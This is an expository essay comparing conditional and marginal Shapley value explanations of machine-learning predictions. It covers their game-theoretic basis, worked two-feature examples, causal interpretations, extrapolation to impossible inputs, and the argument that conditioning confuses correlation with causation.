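# Do conditional Shapley explanations assume that correlated features cause one another?

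## How a Shapley explanation handles features it treats as unknown

A Shapley explanation divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its features, which are inputs such as a person's age or income. To find each feature's share, the method estimates what the model would predict from only some of them. The conditional version does this by filling in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that this treats correlation as causation. Defenders of the conditional version reply that it answers a question about prediction, and that prediction doesn't require knowing what causes what.

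### Sharing out a prediction

The method comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how the members of a team could fairly divide a joint payoff. Suppose the players join the team one at a time. A player may add less by arriving late than by arriving early, because someone already on the team has the same skill. Shapley's solution is to give each player the average of what they add across every possible order of arrival.

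For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, with no feature known, and adds features one by one until it reaches the actual prediction for the case at hand. At each step, the features that count as known form a coalition, written S. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. With M features there are M! possible orderings (M! means M × (M − 1) × … × 1), and the Shapley value of feature i, written φi, is its average contribution:

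φi = (1/M!) × the sum, over all orderings, of v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the Shapley value in this form. Many of the orderings repeat the same comparison, though. The order among the features ahead of i makes no difference to v, and neither does the order among those behind it. Grouping the repeats gives the version that most papers print:

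φi = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Using coalitions instead of orderings saves much more computation as the number of features grows. Ten features have 3,628,800 orderings but only 1,024 coalitions. With two features, the formula is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

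The shares always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one, because the intermediate steps cancel in every ordering. Shapley proved that no other rule has both this property and three others: features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares, a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets a share of zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. These four properties don't determine what v should be.

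### Two value functions

Choosing the value function v is difficult because most models can't run on only some of their inputs. A model trained on age, income and blood pressure needs all three numbers to produce an output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify 26 explanation methods that get around this by simulating the removal of features. Some replace the missing values with zero or another default. Others train a separate model for each set of features, or draw the missing values at random from a distribution. For Shapley explanations, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice".

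Two value functions dominate the literature. Both average the model's output over possible values of the unknown features, but they average over different values. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where f is the model, X is a randomly chosen case, x is the case to explain, x_S is the part of x that belongs to the known features, and E stands for an average. The marginal value function is

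v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the features outside S, which here follow their ordinary distribution in the data whatever the known values happen to be.

Rozenfeld illustrates the difference with a small table of data. The conditional version averages the model's predictions over only the rows in which the known features have the same values as in the case being explained. The marginal version keeps every row, replaces the known features' values with those from the case, and averages the model's predictions for the altered rows.

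Both versions have practical drawbacks. The conditional version needs an estimate of how the unknown features vary given the known ones, because exact matches are rare when features are continuous. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares six classes of method for producing that estimate. The marginal version doesn't need one, but its altered rows may combine values that hardly ever occur together, and the model then has to extrapolate. Because the marginal version takes the unknown features together from real rows, it keeps their correlations with one another and loses only their link to the known features. Quantitative Input Influence, an older method on Covert and colleagues' list, draws each unknown feature separately, so it also loses the correlations among the unknown features.

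The two functions both give the average prediction when no features are known and f(x) when all features are known. They can differ only for coalitions in which some features are known and others aren't. If the features are independent, they agree there too, because knowing some features doesn't change the distribution of the others, so both functions average over the same values.

Rozenfeld states this result for uncorrelated features, which is slightly too broad. Suppose X1 varies symmetrically around zero and X2 is its square. Their correlation is zero, but X1 completely determines X2, and the two value functions differ for a model that uses X2. The result does hold for uncorrelated features that are jointly normal, because such features are independent.

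The present dispute started with a paper that used both functions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which became the most popular form of the method. They defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they offered an approximation that assumes features are independent, which replaces the conditional expectation with the marginal one. Olsen and colleagues want the conditional values, so they treat the approximation as biased whenever features depend on one another.

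Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, took the opposite view. They argued that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional expectation made it worse. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, say the marginal version has since become dominant in recent research and in the most common software. But Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, says the choice is "not a settled matter", because the two versions measure different things.

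### Two small models

Two models, each with two features, show how much the choice matters. In both, X1 and X2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is x = (1, 1.5).

- Model A: f = 10·X2
- Model B: f = 5·X1 + 10·X2

Model A does not use X1, so changing X1 while X2 stays fixed does not change the output. Model A predicts 15 for this case and model B predicts 20. Both models have an average prediction of 0.

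The conditional version also depends on how well one feature predicts the other. For standardised, jointly normal features, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the other's value. This is a special case of a formula that Chen and colleagues use for any number of normal features. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected X2 is 0.8 when X1 is 1, and the expected X1 is 1.2 when X2 is 1.5. Because both models are linear, we can substitute these expected values directly into f.

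| | Model A, marginal | Model A, conditional | Model B, marginal | Model B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v, only X1 known | 0 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| v, only X2 known | 15 | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| v, both known | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Credit to X1 (φ1) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Credit to X2 (φ2) | 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

For model A, the marginal and conditional versions differ only in the second row, where X1 is known and X2 is not. The marginal version ignores the value of X1 and averages 10·X2 over all the values X2 can take, which gives 0. The conditional version averages over the values X2 takes when X1 is 1, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. In the conditional version, X1 therefore adds 8 when it comes first, and X2 adds the remaining 7. When X2 comes first, it adds all 15 and X1 adds nothing. Averaged over the two orderings, X1 gets 4 and X2 gets 11, so a feature the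 model doesn't use receives more than a quarter of the credit. This doesn't break Shapley's rule about players who add nothing, because that rule concerns v, and learning X1 changes v.

Model B uses both features. In the conditional version, when only X2 is known, the expected output is 15 from X2 itself plus 5 × 1.2 = 6 from the value of X1 expected given X2, for a total of 21. Learning that X1 is actually 1 lowers the output to 20, which is the model's prediction. X1 adds 13 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, for an average of 6. X2 adds 21 when it comes first and 7 when it comes second, for an average of 14. In the marginal version, each feature adds its own weight times its own value in either ordering, which gives 5 for X1 and 15 for X2.

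The same steps work for any linear model f = β1·X1 + β2·X2 with standardised, jointly normal features and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley values are

φ1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

φ2 = β2x2 + (ρ/2)(β1x2 − β2x1)

The first term in each line is the marginal Shapley value, and the second is the effect of conditioning. The two second terms cancel, so conditioning only moves credit from one feature to the other. Rozenfeld, who gives these formulas, finds the second terms difficult to interpret, but the worked models suggest an interpretation. X1 gains (ρ/2)β2x1 because, when X1 comes first in the ordering, it helps to predict X2. It loses (ρ/2)β1x2 because, when X2 comes first, X2 has already made part of X1's contribution predictable. The gain is 4 in both models, while the loss is 3 in model B and 0 in model A.

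Conditioning can make the credit among correlated features more or less even, depending on the case as well as the model. Chen and colleagues saw it become more even in a simulation of three features with weights 1, 2 and 3, for a case in which every feature had the value 1. By the formula, a correlation of 0.8 between the last two features moves their shares from 2 and 3 to 2.4 and 2.6. For model B at x = (1, 2.5), the credit becomes less even, going from 5 and 25 in the marginal version to 4 and 26 in the conditional version.

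At x = (1, 2), both versions give 5 and 20, even though the features are as correlated as before. Conditioning raises the two middle values of v by the same amount there, so the changes cancel. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree only when features are independent. This is right as a claim about all models and cases, but a single explanation may be the same with either function.

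### Observing a value and setting it

The reason X1 and X2 are correlated doesn't matter to someone who observes X1 and wants to guess X2, but it matters a great deal to someone who changes X1 and wants to know what will happen to X2. Someone who notices that the air is warm can infer that it is probably summer, but heating the air does not make it summer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X1 = 1) for an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside, to distinguish it from the observation that X1 = 1.

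A causal graph shows what an intervention can change. Its arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Setting a variable removes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value, but keeps the arrows that point out of it. In an acyclic graph, where no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, two features can become correlated in three basic ways: X1 causes X2, X2 causes X1, or a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. In a graph with cycles, they can also be correlated through a feedback loop, in which each feature affects the other.

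*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives one example of each. All four have the same joint distribution of X1 and X2, so no amount of data on the two features could distinguish the examples. In the first, X1 is the season, X2 is the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals. In the second, X1 is the temperature, X2 is the season, and the model predicts hotel occupancy. The other two concern obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The two conditions may share a genetic cause, or each may make the other worse. In all four examples, the prediction depends on X2 alone, as in model A.

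Their results, with the numbers used above, give the following expected values:

| Why the features are correlated | X2 after observing X1 = 1 | X2 after setting X1 = 1 | X1 after observing X2 = 1.5 | X1 after setting X2 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Confounder | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Feedback loop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

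Each observing column has the same value in every row. In the setting columns, setting a cause still changes its effect, but setting an effect gives no information about its cause, so the cause's expected value stays at its average of 0. With a confounder, setting either feature leaves the other's expected value at 0. For the feedback loop row, Heskes and colleagues also assume that the correlation is the resting state of a process in which the two features keep responding to each other. If someone holds one feature at a new value, the other settles where it would normally be found alongside that value.

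In model A, when only X1 is known, the conditional value function gives 8 for all four graphs because it depends only on the joint distribution. Intervening on X1 would also give 8 if X1 causes X2 or if the two form a loop, but it would give 0 if X2 causes X1 or if a confounder explains the correlation. Rozenfeld objects that conditioning adds causal links that may not exist. But the marginal value function ignores the graph too, giving 0 in all four cases, including the two in which changing X1 would change X2 and, through it, the prediction.

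Confusingly, many papers, including Chen and colleagues', call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". The usage comes from a calculation with a confounder. Janzing and colleagues consider three features that share a cause and together influence an outcome. To find the average outcome after observing the first feature, they average over the values that the other two take alongside it. To find the average outcome after setting the first feature, they average over the ordinary joint distribution of the other two, which has exactly the form of the marginal value function.

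A different graph would give a different result, as the table shows. Janzing and colleagues nevertheless apply this calculation to every model, because the intervention they have in mind changes the numbers entered into the model, not the things those numbers describe. For example, entering a different season into the bicycle model does not change the temperature that the user has entered.

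## The causal case for ignoring correlations between features

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version of Shapley explanations by distinguishing a feature in the world from the value entered into the model. In a bank's credit model, for example, the money an applicant earns is distinct from the number in the income field. The number normally copies the real income, so the distinction makes no difference in everyday use. It matters when someone asks what the model would do with a different number for the same applicant.

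### Changing the input and leaving the world alone

Janzing and colleagues write X̃1, …, X̃n for the real features and X1, …, Xn for the program's inputs. In their causal graph, an arrow runs from each real feature to its input, and from every input to the output Y, which is the number the program returns, not the real outcome the user wants to predict. No arrow runs from one input to another, or from an input back into the world. The real features can be related in any way. One may cause another, they may share a cause, or the real outcome may cause them all, as a disease causes its symptoms.

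Suppose someone now sets the inputs in a coalition S to the values x_S. This removes the arrows that run into those inputs. The other inputs go on copying their own real features, which stay as they were because editing an input changes nothing in the world. These inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves:

P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = P(X_rest)

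The program computes its output from the fixed values together with the usual ones, so the average output is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument's only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program. It doesn't require knowing which of the real features cause which others.

Model A returns 10·X2, so entering 1 for X1 leaves the average output at 0. The conditional version gives 8, which would be right for someone whose X1 really is 1, but a number an experimenter types in carries no information about X2. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right way to drop features from a model, and illustrate this with two identical binary features, only one of which the model uses.

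They credit the idea to an earlier paper, which they say already contained all of it, at least implicitly. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a hypothetical moving company that screens job applicants with a model. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. An analyst finds that the model approves 20% of the women, then replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number of approvals doesn't change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises the hiring of women by 20%. The analyst can conclude that lifting ability influences the model's decisions about women more than gender does, even though gender is strongly correlated with the hiring decisions.

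The difference could matter in court because, as Datta and colleagues point out, a company that selects for lifting ability might be able to defend this as a business necessity. Randomising the inputs one at a time helps to show whether that defence applies, whereas a correlation between gender and hiring would not.

The derivation is sound, but it covers only edits to the inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) starts from the more general value function E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], which depends on the causal graph, and describes the marginal version as the special case in which the graph separates inputs from real features. Heskes and colleagues don't separate them, so intervening on the season in their bicycle example also changes the temperature.

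### A test with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions numerically. To measure errors they needed a correct answer, which they took from linear models. For f(x) = α0 + α1x1 + … + αnxn, the difference between the actual and the average prediction is

f(x) − E[f(X)] = α1(x1 − E[X1]) + … + αn(xn − E[Xn])

They treated each term αj(xj − E[Xj]) as the true contribution of feature j, and counted any departure from it as an error.

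Janzing and colleagues' first experiment used three jointly normal features with mean 0. One coefficient was zero, and in each of 1,000 runs they drew the other coefficients, the covariances and the case to explain at random. The second was nearly the same but had ten features, three of which had a coefficient of zero. The third used a public dataset of human activity recorded with smartphones, with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicts one of them from the other three. They only needed to know the model's coefficients, so it didn't have to predict well.

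They calculated the conditional values with the exact normal distributions in the first two experiments. In the third, they used an estimate that gives more weight to rows whose known features are close to those of the case. They report that the marginal values came closer to the true contributions and present this as numerical evidence that the marginal version is the better choice.

The problem is that the test measures how far each version is from the marginal one, because αj(xj − E[Xj]) is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. In the marginal version, a feature outside the coalition adds αjE[Xj] to the expected output, and a feature inside it adds αjxj. Moving feature j into the coalition therefore changes v by αj(xj − E[Xj]), whichever other features are already there, so the average over all orderings is the same number. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic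 Fairness* (2026) gives this formula for the marginal version.

The only remaining error in the marginal version is sampling error, because the software estimates the averages from a limited number of rows. With 1,000 rows, this error is typically about 0.03 for a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Janzing and colleagues note that the most precise marginal values came mainly from the features with a coefficient of zero. This is because any error in the estimated average for those features is multiplied by zero.

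The conditional version can't do as well, however many rows it has. Its errors would be 4 for X1 and −4 for X2 in model A, and 1 and −1 in model B. These are the amounts of credit that conditioning moves. Someone who took the conditional values as the truth, as Olsen and colleagues do, would get the opposite ranking from the same runs.

The standard used by Janzing and colleagues, αj(xj − E[Xj]), is the change in the output when someone replaces the average value of input j with its actual value and leaves the other inputs alone. This is a good reason to prefer it for anyone who already accepts that an explanation should describe the effects of editing inputs, but it is not an independent reason. The terms also add up to the right total, but this doesn't favor the standard because the conditional shares do too. The experiments measure how much the two versions differ in practice, but they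 add no support to the causal argument.

Janzing and colleagues separately defend measuring each feature against its average. Suppose a model adds two independent features, both of which have the value 2. If their averages are 1.2 and 1.7, their shares are 0.8 and 0.3, although they enter the model in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi had called this kind of result a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction, which seems right when the aim is to explain a difference from the average. But this is no reason to prefer either conditional or marginal Shapley values, since the two agree when features are independent.

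### Combinations that never occur

Setting some inputs while the others vary as usual can produce combinations that don't exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. To explain a prediction for a licensed driver, the marginal version keeps the licence and draws ages from the whole population, which may include children. The explanation can then include the model's prediction for a licensed ten-year-old.

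Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a case in which almost every altered row is impossible. A model has two normal features, X1 and X2, and a third that its designer defined as X3 = X1·X2. When X1 and X2 are known and X3 is not, the marginal version combines the known values with products from other rows, which almost never equal x1·x2. The model has no training data for such rows, and Kumar and colleagues object that its predictions for them affect the explanation of a real case even though they may be irrelevant to it.

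We can see the effect by comparing two very simple models. One returns X3 and the other returns X1·X2. They make the same prediction for every case that can occur, so no amount of testing on real data would distinguish them. If X1 and X2 are independent and the case to explain is x = (2, 3, 6), the Shapley values are:

| | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 | Credit to X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = X3, marginal | 0 | 0 | 6 |
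| f = X1·X2, marginal | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Either model, conditional | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The marginal version separates the two models completely, while the conditional version can't separate them because it averages only over cases that can occur. Janzing and colleagues could fairly count this in the marginal version's favour, since the two models do read different inputs. The difference is easy to understand when the model is a one-term formula, but a large trained model's outputs on impossible rows may be an accident of the training algorithm.

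The example also shows that the causal argument assumes no input affects another. If the software calculates X3 as the product of the other two entries, typing in a new X1 changes X3. The causal graph of Janzing and colleagues has no arrows between inputs, so it no longer describes the program. Their equation still holds for someone who overrides the calculated product, but not for someone who fills in the form and lets the software calculate X3.

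Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, works out the effect of extrapolation exactly for another model. X1 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. X2 is 1 when X1 is above zero and 0 otherwise. The model is

f = β0 + β1X1 + β12X1X2

When X1 is negative, the last term disappears and the prediction follows a line with slope β1. When X1 is positive, the slope is β1 + β12. The coefficient β12 therefore plays no part in any real prediction for a negative X1. But for a case with a negative x1, the marginal Shapley values are

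φ1 = (β1 + β12/4)x1 − γβ12/2

φ2 = −(β12/4)x1 − γβ12/2

where γ, about 0.40, is the average of X1·X2. The terms with γ are unremarkable. A larger β12 raises the average prediction, which is the starting point of every Shapley explanation, and the same terms appear in the conditional version. The terms with β12x1 come from extrapolation. When X1 is known and X2 isn't, half of the altered rows combine a negative X1 with X2 = 1. There the model extends the right-hand line to the left of zero, where no data lie. The further x1 is from zero, the more credit this moves between the two features.

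Other models of the same data extrapolate in other ways. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and gives each group a single prediction, so it continues flat where its data end. Rozenfeld calculates the shares for a tree that splits the cases by X2 first, and notes that an equally good tree might not use X2 at all. Suppose that β0 = 0, β1 = 1, β12 = 4 and x1 = −2, and that both trees have enough splits to follow the lines closely. Every model then predicts −2, against an average prediction of 1.60, so the shares must add up to −3.60:

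| Model | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that extends each line, marginal | −4.80 | 1.20 |
| Tree that splits on X2 first, marginal | −2.10 | −1.50 |
| Tree that doesn't use X2, marginal | −3.60 | 0 |
| Any of the three, conditional | −2.40 | −1.20 |

In the marginal version, X2 raises the prediction, lowers it or has no effect, depending on the model, even though all three models make the same prediction for every case that can occur. Marginal explanations can therefore be misleading about how a model behaves on real cases, because they also depend on its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

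The problem affects images as well as tables of numbers. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, consider methods that remove parts of an image by turning pixels black. If a classifier tends to label any picture with many black pixels as a dog, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a real dog. Blacking out pixels is cruder than replacing them with pixels from other images, but both methods produce pictures unlike any in the training data.

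### A practical fault or one of principle?

Rozenfeld accepts that extrapolation is a problem but still prefers the marginal version. In the first of the two 2024 papers, Rozenfeld attributes the problem to sparse data and to models that extrapolate poorly, and calls such issues "more of a practical nature". Rozenfeld argues that analysts can often remedy the marginal version's faults at least partly, even when some combinations of values are impossible, whereas the conditional version violates a basic principle of statistics.

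This is a good reply when combinations are rare but possible. Rozenfeld's second paper uses data on about 680,000 French car insurance policies. The insurers give each driver a score that starts at 100 and falls to 50 for the best records. Drivers aged 18 to 23 seldom have a score near 50, because the score takes time to fall. But such drivers could exist, and they would make claims at some true rate. With more data or a better model, predictions for them would get closer to that rate, and different models would agree more closely.

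There is no such fact for impossible combinations. If the law gives no ten-year-old a licence, no data could show how often licensed ten-year-olds have accidents. In the example with two slopes, we could never use a larger sample to distinguish between the three models, because they fit every possible observation equally well.

Whitehouse and colleagues meet the same limit when they estimate marginal Shapley values for the true relation between features and outcome, instead of for a particular model. Their method assumes, among other things, that the rows the marginal version creates could also occur in the real data. They note that this assumption generally fails when the created rows and the real rows cover different ranges of values. A fitted model always has marginal values because it returns a number for any input, but there is no true average outcome for a person who could not exist.

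Another reply relies on the distinction between inputs and real features. If the question is what the program returns when someone edits its inputs, its output for a licensed ten-year-old is a correct part of the answer and needs no remedy. But then the explanation partly describes behaviour that no user will encounter. An auditor checking the code may want to know about that behaviour, but it is of little use to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

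Analysts who do want to leave out the impossible rows must first know which rows those are, and this depends on how the features are related. Taufiq and his co-authors, two of whom had worked on the original causal argument with Janzing, take this route. They keep the intervention but average only over a region Z of realistic cases:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

In the example with two slopes, this remedy removes all the rows in which X2 doesn't match the sign of X1. When X1 is known to be −2, only X2 = 0 remains. When X2 is known to be 0, only the negative values of X1 remain, in their usual proportions. The marginal version then averages over the same cases as the conditional version, so it gives the same shares, −2.40 and −1.20, for all three models.

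When the relations between features are less extreme, the two differ, and the result moves towards the marginal values as the region grows. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region protects better against extrapolation but makes the values less faithful to the features' causal contributions. They tried the method on 500 cases with two features, X1 and X2, whose correlation was 0.85, and an output equal to X1. The method gave the unused X2 more credit than X1 in 4% of cases, compared with none for the marginal version and more than 30% for the conditional one.

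Rozenfeld's remedy is to calculate marginal values separately within groups, such as drivers of the same age. This also brings in outside information, because the analyst needs to know what causes what to decide how much credit age should get. Describing extrapolation as a practical fault is therefore accurate for sparse data but fits impossible combinations of features poorly. When a combination is impossible, the analyst can either accept an explanation that depends on arbitrary predictions or bring back some of the dependence between features that the causal argument set aside.

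### The marginal version today

Even so, the marginal version has become the usual choice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the most common value function and adopts it without discussing the alternative at that point. The causal argument contributed to this, and convenience probably did too. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the creators of SHAP came to favour the marginal version in 2020 because of its causal interpretation.

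The practical benefits to users of ignoring correlations are less clear. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight variants of Shapley explanations on five datasets about risks such as fraud and loan default. On automatic measures, such as how stable an explanation is when the inputs change slightly, the marginal version and a close relative, which draws each unknown feature separately, gave the most balanced results. The conditional version spread credit over more features and was more sensitive to small changes. It was also harder to approximate. The fast method used for all the variants agreed with a slower calculation on the top feature 80% of the time for the marginal version and 63% for the conditional one, so the conditional version's results may partly reflect the difficulty of estimating it.

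The researchers then asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to judge cases with and without explanations, and collected 3,735 reviews. No variant reliably made the decisions more accurate. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the marginal version raised them by 11%, which could be chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that added confidence without added accuracy may lead people to rely too much on a model. This is a reason to be cautious about conditional explanations in such work, but it doesn't show that the marginal ones describe the model correctly, because an explanation can fail to impress people whether or not it is correct.

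Recent papers also interpret the causal argument narrowly. *FADO* (2026), which proposes a way to learn causal explanations from data, points out that the claim of Janzing and colleagues concerns the predictor's inputs and identifies effects in the world only if no feature affects another. If X1 influences X2 in the world, drawing X2 without regard to X1 can create pairs of values that would not arise even if someone intervened on X1. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn that explanations of this type describe the effects of outside interventions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. If a marginal explanation shows that income lowered an applicant's score, the applicant can infer how entering a different income would have changed the score. Whether earning more would have the same effect depends on what else would change with their income.

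*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares marginal and conditional Shapley values with causal Shapley values, which use interventions on the real features. It finds that the marginal and conditional values both misrepresent the process that generated the data, because neither accounts for the causal graph. In the graph it examines, the conditional values are closer to the causal ones, since conditioning and intervening give the same result for half of the coalitions.

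## The argument that conditioning turns correlation into causation

Observing a feature and setting it lead to the same expectations about the other features when it causes them, but usually not when they cause it. A conditional Shapley value covers both cases because it averages over every ordering of the features. Rozenfeld argues that this amounts to assuming that correlated features cause each other.

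### One ordering for each causal direction

The argument relies on a variant of the method that Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). An ordinary Shapley value gives every ordering the same weight. An asymmetric Shapley value lets the analyst choose a weight w(π) for each ordering π, as long as the weights add up to 1:

φi = the sum, over all orderings π, of w(π) × ( v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) )

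The usual form gives equal weight to every ordering that places known causes before their effects, and no weight to the others. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) also uses this form, and both papers combine it with the conditional value function. The shares still add up to the right total, but two features that contribute equally to every coalition can get different shares.

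Frye and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex got a fairly small share of the credit for the model's accuracy with ordinary conditional Shapley values but the largest share with the asymmetric version, because it helps predict several later features.

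With only two features, knowing the causal direction leaves a single ordering. If X1 causes X2, the asymmetric values are

φ1 = v({X1}) − v(∅)

φ2 = v({X1, X2}) − v({X1})

where ∅ is the empty coalition. If X2 causes X1, they are

φ1 = v({X1, X2}) − v({X2})

φ2 = v({X2}) − v(∅)

Rozenfeld averages the two explanations and gets the conditional Shapley values. Models A and B confirm this:

| | Model A, credit to X1 | Model A, credit to X2 | Model B, credit to X1 | Model B, credit to X2 |
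|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 first (X1 causes X2) | 8 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| X2 first (X2 causes X1) | 0 | 15 | −1 | 21 |
| Average | 4 | 11 | 6 | 14 |

The model with two slopes gives the same kind of result. For the case with x1 = −2, formulas in Rozenfeld's second paper give X1 a share of −3.60 and X2 a share of 0 if X1 causes X2. If X2 causes X1, the shares are −1.20 for X1 and −2.39 for X2. The averages across the two causal directions, −2.40 for X1 and −1.20 for X2, are the conditional Shapley values.

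### Arrows between correlated features

Rozenfeld explains this result with a causal graph in which a confounder makes X1 and X2 correlated. Like Janzing and colleagues, Rozenfeld separates the real features from the model's inputs. Setting the input X1 cuts its link to the confounder, so X2 should keep its usual distribution. The conditional version instead draws X2 from the values it takes when X1 = 1. In models A and B, this moves the expected value of X2 from 0 to 0.8, as if an arrow ran from X1 to X2. When X2 is the known feature, the expected value of X1 moves from 0 to 1.2, as if the arrow ran from X2 to X1.

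Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning turns correlations into causal effects. With more features, these causal links run both ways between every correlated pair, and the Shapley value is a "superposition" of all of them, whether or not they are real. Rozenfeld therefore calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" and advises against using it when features are correlated.

No one seems to have replied directly to the paper, but researchers still repeat the charge. Sarpong and Commey credit Janzing and colleagues with the argument that the conditional value function confuses association with causation. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* raises a similar objection with a model of salaries in which age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. Conditioning on a person's education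 changes their expected age, even though education does not affect age.

The paper gives probabilities for a version in which every variable is either low or high, so we can work out how much this matters. A quarter of all employees are in the older group, but half of those with more education are. Suppose we know only that someone has more education. The possible values for the chance of a high salary are:

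| How the unknown features vary | Chance of a high salary |
|---|---|
| As they would if someone set education to high | 79.9% |
| As they do among people with more education (conditional) | 81.8% |
| As they do among all employees (marginal) | 70.5% |

The conditional figure slightly overestimates education's effect because it also includes seniority that comes from age. The marginal figure underestimates the effect by much more because it leaves out education's real effect on seniority.

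It is also possible to draw an arrow between two features without making a causal claim. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 always satisfies both of these equations:

P(X1, X2) = P(X1) × P(X2 | X1)

P(X1, X2) = P(X2) × P(X1 | X2)

A diagram of the first calculation has an arrow from X1 to X2, and the arrow is reversed for the second. Statisticians call these diagrams Bayesian networks. Companeetz and colleagues, who use them to calculate asymmetric Shapley values, warn that the arrows don't necessarily represent causes. Conditioning on X1 requires only the first equation, which is true regardless of why the features are correlated.

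Rozenfeld's arrows are causal because the argument begins with an intervention on X1 and then uses the conditional distribution to fill in X2. This would be a mistake if the goal were to find the result of the intervention, but estimating X2 from an observed value of X1 involves no intervention.

### Orderings without causal directions

The averaging result follows from the definition of a Shapley value, which is always an average over orderings. It holds for any value function and any set of players, including people joining a team. The causal interpretation of each ordering is added to the calculation, so the result is not independent evidence that the conditional version assumes causation in both directions.

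An example that Heskes and colleagues use for another purpose illustrates this. A model returns 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they are the same. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average prediction is therefore 1/2, so when the model predicts 1, the two features' shares must sum to 1/2. In either ordering, the first feature contributes nothing, because its value alone gives no information about whether the two differ, and the second contributes the whole 1/2. Averaging over the two orderings gives each feature 1/4.

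By Rozenfeld's reasoning, these shares of 1/4 would combine two opposite causal effects between unconnected features. The same would apply to the marginal version, which has the same value function here because the features are independent. Rozenfeld recommends the marginal version, so the averaging result can't be what makes the conditional version unsound.

Researchers also average over orderings when they already know the causal graph. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) measures how much each variable in a graph contributes to the uncertainty about an outcome. The contribution depends on which variables come first, and choosing any one ordering would be arbitrary, so the method uses the Shapley average over orderings, which leaves the arrows in the graph unchanged.

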